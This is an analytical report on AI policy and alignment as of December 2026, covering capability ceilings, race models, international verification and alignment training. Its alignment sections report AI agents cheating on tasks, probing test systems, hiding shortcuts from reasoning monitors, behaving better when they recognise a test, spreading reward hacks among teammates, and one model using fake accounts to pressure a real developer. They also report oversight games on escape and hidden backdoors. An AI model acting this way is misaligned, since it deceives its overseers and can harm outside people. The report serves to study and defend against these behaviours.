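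In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a ceiling would slow progress. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights, and predicted each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose about 6.9 points a year, compared with about 13.3 for the best open-weight models. Progress at fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as usual (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

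Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a ceiling on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning, so the remaining progress might be faster than in his sample. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile, since it would double the time available for work on safety. But models would keep getting more capable under a fixed ceiling on loss, so the measure would slow the growth of capabilities without limiting how far it could go.

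Ivanov's results were much the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material, which helps address Ord's worry about code.

### Gaming and tokenizers

When a measure is used as a limit, companies have a reason to make their models look less capable on it than they are. Kaplan lists several ways to raise a model's measured loss without making it less capable after reinforcement learning. A developer could change how training slows down at the end, add other training objectives, or leave the model unfamiliar with the format of the test data. Raising the loss would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss itself.

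For example, suppose a developer made the pretrained model give 5% of its probability to tokens that never occur. The probability of every real token would fall by 5%, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, enough to offset four months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. The model would still rank the plausible tokens in the same order, and later training could undo the change. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

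Manheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Inspectors could make sabotage harder by choosing the test text themselves and keeping it secret. They would also need access to the pretrained model and its training code to notice the first trick. Kaplan sees an advantage in measuring capability after all training is finished. A company could then score badly only by making its product worse or lying about it, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie.

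Manheim himself objects that a common limit on loss could treat honest companies unequally, because they split text differently. Before a model can read a text, a program called a *tokenizer* splits it into tokens, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 190 for each. Loss is this total divided by the number of tokens. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.76. If the second's splits it into 300, its loss is 0.63. A minimum loss of 0.70 would stop the second model and allow the first.

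Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, and OpenAI researchers quickly replied to Manheim that an adjustment was not hard. Ivanov made one in his study. Manheim accepts that the proposal allows for it, but he objects that rivals should not have to explain why a rule needs changing in order to be treated fairly. Mowshowitz adds that different training data and methods make scores hard to compare. He would start by tracking changes within each company's family of models, which is useful as a warning but not enough for a common limit.

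### Would a cap make AI riskier?

Kaplan also worries that a cap would push companies towards a more dangerous kind of training. If they could not improve pretraining, they could apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper model. They might even move ordinary text prediction into this later stage to escape the limit. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. These would add to the overhang when the limit ended.

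Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is riskier because it can lead to reward hacking. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and scoring, and more training magnifies the effect of a flaw in any of them. Anthropic has linked some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

He also reports results from an automated alignment audit of four models that went through the later stages of training at around the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan interprets this to mean that a stronger pretrained model generalises better from alignment training.

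This is limited evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better under observation. The comparison also varied the strength of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. To test his claim about a cap, Anthropic would have to train a weak model with heavy reinforcement learning until it matched a strong model with light reinforcement learning, then compare their behaviour.

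On the other side, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with the ones they monitor. Neither company has shown which danger grows faster, so a ceiling that covered both stages of training would be safer than one that covered only one.

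### What a ceiling would have to measure

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but he would also use the finished model's capability score and test whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it. He would track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much people still take part in that research. These measures would accompany a rule that Anthropic adopted in November. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes the rule as a 14-day wait before the company uses a new leading model to improve later ones.

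A score for the finished model would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 correctly. But that score depends on which tests the index includes and how much computing power the model may use on them. Anthropic, for example, tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. An owner could also give a model better tools or more time to think after it passed, which would raise its score. Aguirre's cap on the computation used to run AI would help here, since neither a limit on pretraining loss nor a cap on training compute restricts what a model can do with extra computation when it runs.

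The tests of evasion come closest to measuring what OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to preserve. A developer could give a model a harmless but forbidden side task, let a monitor watch it work, and record how often it completes the task unnoticed. The ceiling would then be a rate of undetected success, such as one in a thousand, and better monitoring would raise the capability that developers could safely allow. This would express Altman and Brockman's condition for the first threshold as a number. But a model that recognises the test might fail on purpose, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests in the range where he wants more caution.

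Despite its faults, loss is useful because a model would find it much harder to hide an ability in its loss than in a test of its behaviour. Loss is calculated directly from the probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to ordinary text. If it fell a long way but the evasion score did not change, the developer would have reason to distrust the evasion score. The developer could therefore halt for closer testing before reinforcement learning if the loss fell below an agreed level, even if the ceiling itself applied to the finished system.

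The ceiling would also have to cover models that a company never releases. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public one. Internal models matter most for AI research, which could continue under a limit on individual models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, considers this the basic flaw in capability ceilings and would cap computation instead. A company could keep every model under the ceiling while using those models to find a way to train a much stronger one with a tenth of the computation.

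## Enforcing limits among competing developers

A design limit binds only the developers who adopt it. If one company stops at an agreed level of capability or leaves computer intrusion out of its training data, a rival can still build the more capable system and may take the first company's customers. This is the strongest practical objection to design limits, and it would apply even if every technique for building limited systems worked perfectly.

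### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

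Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

(ε / µ) × s × e = ε / n, which gives s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

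With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle at 0.2, and the chance is 80%. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so its own recklessness is less likely to matter, but it gains as much from cutting corners as it would with fewer rivals.

Knowledge of each other's progress makes the race more dangerous. For µ = 2, where capability counts for more and skipping precautions for less, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

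| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety precautions if that capability is low. When all the capabilities are public, the leader skimps if the second team is close behind. It takes as many precautions as it can without giving the second team a reason to cut its own and overtake. The leader's safety level is then s = lead / e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

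OpenAI and Anthropic have recently revealed to each other a good deal about how close they are by publishing their loss curves. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is harmful unless it helps the companies reach an agreement. The researchers recognise, however, that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out laws, treaties and any chance for a company to see what a rival does and respond.

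### When restraint is rational

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, thinks the incentives may be less destructive than people assume. Many describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

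Suppose a country values a world it leads at 1, a shared outcome at 0.75, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and extinction at 0. Each choice is then worth the chance of avoiding extinction times the value of the outcome. If the rival is rushing, getting there first is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and letting the rival win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the country should rush too. If the rival is going slowly, rushing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, so it should go slowly too. Each country should therefore do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

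This makes the expectation that a rival will cheat partly self-fulfilling. But the result depends on what each side believes and wants. With the same risks, a country that valued the shared outcome below about 0.56 would rush even against a slow rival. A government that thought the danger of extinction was imaginary would also rush, and Carlsmith accepts that no such government would want an agreement.

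He argues for restraint because safety work takes time. At each stage of development, people have to learn enough to make the next stage's systems safe. AI can do much of this research, which he considers essential because human researchers are scarce and slow, but AI also needs time to do it.

A developer can restrain itself on its own. If it is ahead, it can use the time its lead gives it to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." But the lead may be short, especially if everyone has been racing. A developer can also drop out of the race and devote its resources to safety research that it shares with everyone, but the companies still racing would remain as dangerous as before.

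Collective restraint avoids this weakness. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about it even within a single country, but more hopeful there than between countries. A regulator could require a company to show that its next model would be safe, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building any. The companies could keep competing and keep their secrets from each other. No neutral authority exists to do this between countries.

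### What restraint costs

Delay does harm even if everyone cooperates. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is around 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks the first few years would easily meet that threshold, because the simplest safety research would come first, but decades might not. He therefore criticises proposals to keep a ban until someone has a formal proof of safety.

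Carlsmith is more worried about concentration of power. An international body strong enough to hold back both companies and armies would have unprecedented authority. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might use military superiority to impose limits on the rest. Whoever controlled the merged project or the dominant army could abuse that position. Restraint might also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. He notes that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power in a company or a government, so he does not treat this danger as a decisive argument against limits. He wants governments to build the means to slow down and then keep weighing whether to use them.

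### Checking compliance

Chips are the easiest thing to check because a few companies, such as the chipmaker TSMC and its supplier ASML, dominate the supply chain, and large data centres use conspicuous amounts of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of countries could monitor chips. Owners would have to report their chips, and governments would compare the reports with sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. Governments could also demand to inspect suspicious sites.

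Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing, starting with whether they are training new models or running existing ones. At first this would require continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of the monitoring, but Scher and colleagues consider these immature, and relying on them requires knowing where the chips are.

Research on better training methods is much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by reducing the computing power available for experiments, while AI systems doing research might speed it up. Carlsmith still thinks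 a large coalition could be reasonably confident of enforcing the limit for at least a few years.

Evaluators inside a company can see what a chip count cannot reveal, such as an unreleased model or how staff use it in research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, and his plan began with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has since started working with some such evaluators.

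The same access also creates a problem between rival countries. To judge whether an American model is safe, an international evaluator may need to know how the company trained it. If some evaluators secretly worked for China, they could pass those methods to a hidden Chinese project and shorten the delay that the agreement was meant to create. Carlsmith therefore expects rivals to find it harder to jointly approve new systems than to jointly ban them. He suggests that AI-assisted inspection that reveals only the verdict might help, but does not present it as a working method.

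### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, possibly for decades. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. It would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use existing models and develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

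Under the rule, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. The rule would make a large secret run slow, and anyone who wanted to finish sooner would have to gather more chips and risk discovery.

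The proposal would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of three each year. Without such a ban, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its AI projects.

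Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the United States' lead, risk leaking secrets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could misuse. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist and suggest starting with smaller measures such as transparency between governments.

The research ban is the weakest part. Carlsmith points to the Soviet Union, which ran a huge biological weapons programme across many sites in breach of the treaty banning such weapons. A secret project on training methods could be much smaller. He argues that surveillance thorough enough to find every such project would be frightening in itself, and that without it a ban is unlikely to last for decades.

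The plan has also weakened with time. It called for stopping before AI could automate much of AI research, and warned that governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. AI now does a growing share of that research, so an agreement signed today would need both kinds of control, which is more intrusive.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead of an agreement. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. If one came close, the others would sabotage its project, first covertly, for example with cyberattacks that ruin a training run, and if necessary by attacking its data centres.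 They expect this threat to deter countries from trying. They call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

The threat of sabotage could restrain rivals without requiring them to trust each other or share secrets. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage in restraint that could emerge from existing rivalries, but at first glance he finds the arrangement "dangerously unstable". It works only while countries cannot defend their projects against sabotage. A country that found a good defence could go ahead, so its rivals would have a reason to strike before the defence was ready.

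Sabotage also requires a visible target and a judgement about when to act. A government watching a rival's data centre may be unable to tell whether a training run will produce a somewhat better commercial model or a decisive military advantage. By the time it has proof, it may be too late to act, but acting on suspicion may start a war over a commercial model. The threat of sabotage may work better in support of an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where others could destroy them if the agreement collapsed.

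### The position in December 2026

No government has imposed a ceiling on AI capabilities. In the United States, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on 29 September. Robles reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

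The six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have now agreed to the dates reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. These commitments do not limit what a company may build, though auditors and standards could later help enforce a limit.

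Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wants binding rules, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would limit each developer to four to six such steps a year, without capping the ability of any model. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

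Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. The difference fits the race model, since a company can be much more cautious without falling behind when its rivals must be equally cautious.

The proposal has critics on both sides of the debate over how fast AI should advance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Responding to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the plan but criticizes Anthropic's underlying strategy of trying to lead the field and draw other companies towards its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead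 also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the benefit of rivals copying them does not outweigh the harm of rivals also matching its pace.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which could come too late if the company was already using the model internally for research. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a design limit. It would put government evaluators inside companies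 and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

An American law would not stop a Chinese company from training a stronger model and publishing the weights. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap may now be slightly smaller, at least in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in early November, roughly matched June's Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests, a lag of about five months. The gap in other abilities may be different.

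A single wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within a five-month lead. Two waits in a row would use up most or all of it if the American companies made no progress while waiting and their Chinese rivals kept their pace. Both assumptions are pessimistic, since people and older models could continue the research, and the rivals may slow down when they have less to copy. But a later limit cannot recall model weights that a developer has already published.

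### The same problem for alignment

Developers who rely on alignment still need to influence their competitors. If one company builds an aligned system and another builds an equally powerful one that tries to escape human control, the first company's success may not protect anyone. The race model also applies here, because s can stand for any precaution that slows a team down, including months spent testing a model's goals. Open weights make the problem harder, because anyone who downloads an aligned model can train it to behave differently.

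Alignment has an advantage over design limits if it adds little expense. A company might voluntarily adopt a method that made its models more reliable, because customers would want the result, while a design limit nearly always gives up something that a rival could sell. An aligned system without a limit might also help defend against a dangerous one. Amodei expects careful developers' systems to be among the best tools for this. A developer that had limited its own systems might face a stronger attacker.

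An agreement to build only aligned systems would be harder to enforce than a cap on computation. An inspector can count chips and estimate how many operations they have performed. To check alignment, the inspector would need a test of a model's goals that is reliable even if the model recognises it.

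## Aligning a system with no capability limit

A developer that relies on alignment instead of limiting capability must do four things. It must specify what behaviour is acceptable and train the system to behave that way. It must ensure that this behaviour holds in situations that training did not cover, including ones where a failure would be catastrophic. It must also confirm that the behaviour will hold before the system has a chance to do serious harm.

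Training can appear to succeed and still teach the wrong thing. CNAS (2026), an American think tank on national security, describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in an obstacle course. During training the coin was always at the right end. When testers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, and nothing in its training could have revealed the difference.

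High stakes cause a similar problem. A model that shares its developer's aims and one that behaves well only because it expects to be caught will act the same until they could get away with misbehaving. But a developer cannot safely test for this difference by giving a powerful system a real opportunity to seize control.

### How developers train for alignment now

Leading developers begin by writing down the behaviour they want. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The model first learns to imitate examples of good answers. People, or another model working from the written principles, then choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning trains the model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and agents also train on tasks that a computer can score. Before release, the developer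 tests the model for deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour, and trains it further if the results are poor.

The model learns whatever behavior scores well, which may differ from the written principles. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the usual result as "apparent-success-seeking", which means making a task look well done, sometimes at the expense of doing it. The essay attributes this to a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training and finds no sign of coherent hostile goals or deliberate sabotage.

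Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and a prohibition increased cheating in four models. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. The rule was clear enough in these exercises, so the remaining cheating probably came from how training had taught the models to respond to it.

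### Scalable oversight

All of this training depends on somebody being able to judge the model's work. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to let weaker overseers judge stronger systems. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one, in the hope that flaws are easier to recognise when an opponent points them out. Developers could also build a chain in which people check a model slightly more capable than themselves, that model helps check a stronger one, and so on.

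Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to maintain oversight and a Houdini tries to defeat it.

| Game | The Houdini tries to | The Guard tries to | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
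|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without being identified | Identify the killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win the judge over to its assigned answer | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious flaw in a working program | Spot the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4% |

The gap is in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. If G and H are the two players' ratings in a game, then:

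P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when Houdini is rated 400 points higher. Each model had a separate rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. The table's 400-point gap is in general ratings, so the result also depends on how much general ability helps in each role.

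Greater capability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis in three of the games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, and in Mafia they improved faster at detecting deception than at deceiving. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the Houdinis more, because more capable models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

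The success rates are still low because a weak Guard faces a strong Houdini. Debate's 51.7% is barely above chance, and it looks better than the other rates only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the capability gap widens, and they already assume the best number of intermediate overseers.

A chain of overseers involves a trade-off, because every step has to succeed:

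P(chain succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and each point of general ability adds one point to either role. The developer wants to oversee a model 400 points more capable than the first trusted Guard. A single jump would cancel the advantage and succeed 50% of the time. Two jumps of 200 points would each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% overall. Three equal jumps would each succeed 82% of the time, or 56% overall. Without the initial advantage, one jump would succeed 9% of the time and two jumps 6%. Splitting the increase into smaller jumps can therefore help when the task favours the overseer, but otherwise lowers the chance of success.

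These percentages are weak evidence about the chance of losing control. The models were told to play a part, and Engels and colleagues extrapolated from single games to chains whose steps might not be independent. Real backdoors can span many files, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than escaping. A developer may also get many chances to catch a model that misbehaves often. The experiment is more useful for comparing oversight methods. It suggests looking for tasks in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from extra ability than the system it oversees does.

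### Tests of current models

Alignment training can make a large difference to behaviour. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free space in a shared store of program files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

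| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so greater capability has not made cheating unavoidable. The differences among Google's own models also suggest that a developer can change the rate a great deal. But a company that ran a million similar tasks a day at the lowest rate would still get 8,000 dishonest results a day. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also mentions an August Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious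 kinds of misbehaviour.

Harder tests gave worse results. UK AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in the summer. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. It used an AI monitor to find such actions and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some.

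A model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group, and a developer who tests one agent at a time would miss most of this effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated after seeing it. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

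Misbehaviour has also affected people outside the tests. In a hacking exercise set by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have noticed the test.

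### Evidence that training can spoil

That disagreement is hard to settle because developers use the same kinds of evidence to train a model and to check it. Google described an accidental example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts, so anyone monitoring its reasoning would have thought it more honest than it was.

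Google gave this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In a more encouraging result from the same report, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. Mowshowitz describes another case of such pressure besides Google's accident, saying in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading "Quite a Lot".

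OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can still catch a problem before release. The company shelved the model's planned October release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI accepted a commercial loss to act on the result, as an alignment strategy requires. The episode also shows that one of the most experienced developers could train a leading model that behaved worse than the company wanted.

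GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying problem in those weeks. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company has only trained its models to do well on alignment tests. She also notes that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on, but a model could still detect that it is being tested.

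### METR's review and the role of limited capability

Anthropic has published a detailed argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating had risen to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues first that the company's models probably lack strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to do harmful things without detection. It adds that the known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, that severe hidden misalignment in all situations is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

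Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but their confidence came mainly from the models' limited capabilities and less from alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions.

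METR had found something similar earlier in the year, when it examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

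According to METR's assessment, the models of mid-2026 were safe largely because their capabilities were limited. A system limited by design would be safe for the same reason, but nobody designed the limits of the 2026 models, and a developer who keeps raising capabilities will eventually remove them. The record of 2026 is therefore weaker evidence for unlimited systems than it seems, because alignment has not yet had to keep models safe on its own.

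That help may not last long. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR showed that the available evidence could not establish that alignment training had succeeded, but did not show that it had failed. It also did not show that developers could deliberately hold capabilities at a safe level, an approach that faces the difficulties of measurement and competition already described.

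### AI systems as alignment researchers

Early experiments partly support the hope that AI will do much of the work needed to align its successors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into other models. One target had a hidden aim of exploiting errors in the reward models used to train it. A single agent identified this aim 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. A different agent, which questioned models broadly for odd behaviour, found 7 out of 10 planted quirks.

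In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* went further and had AI develop new methods. The problem was a small version of scalable oversight, in which a strong model learns from the answers of a weaker one. Success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (strong model taught by weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

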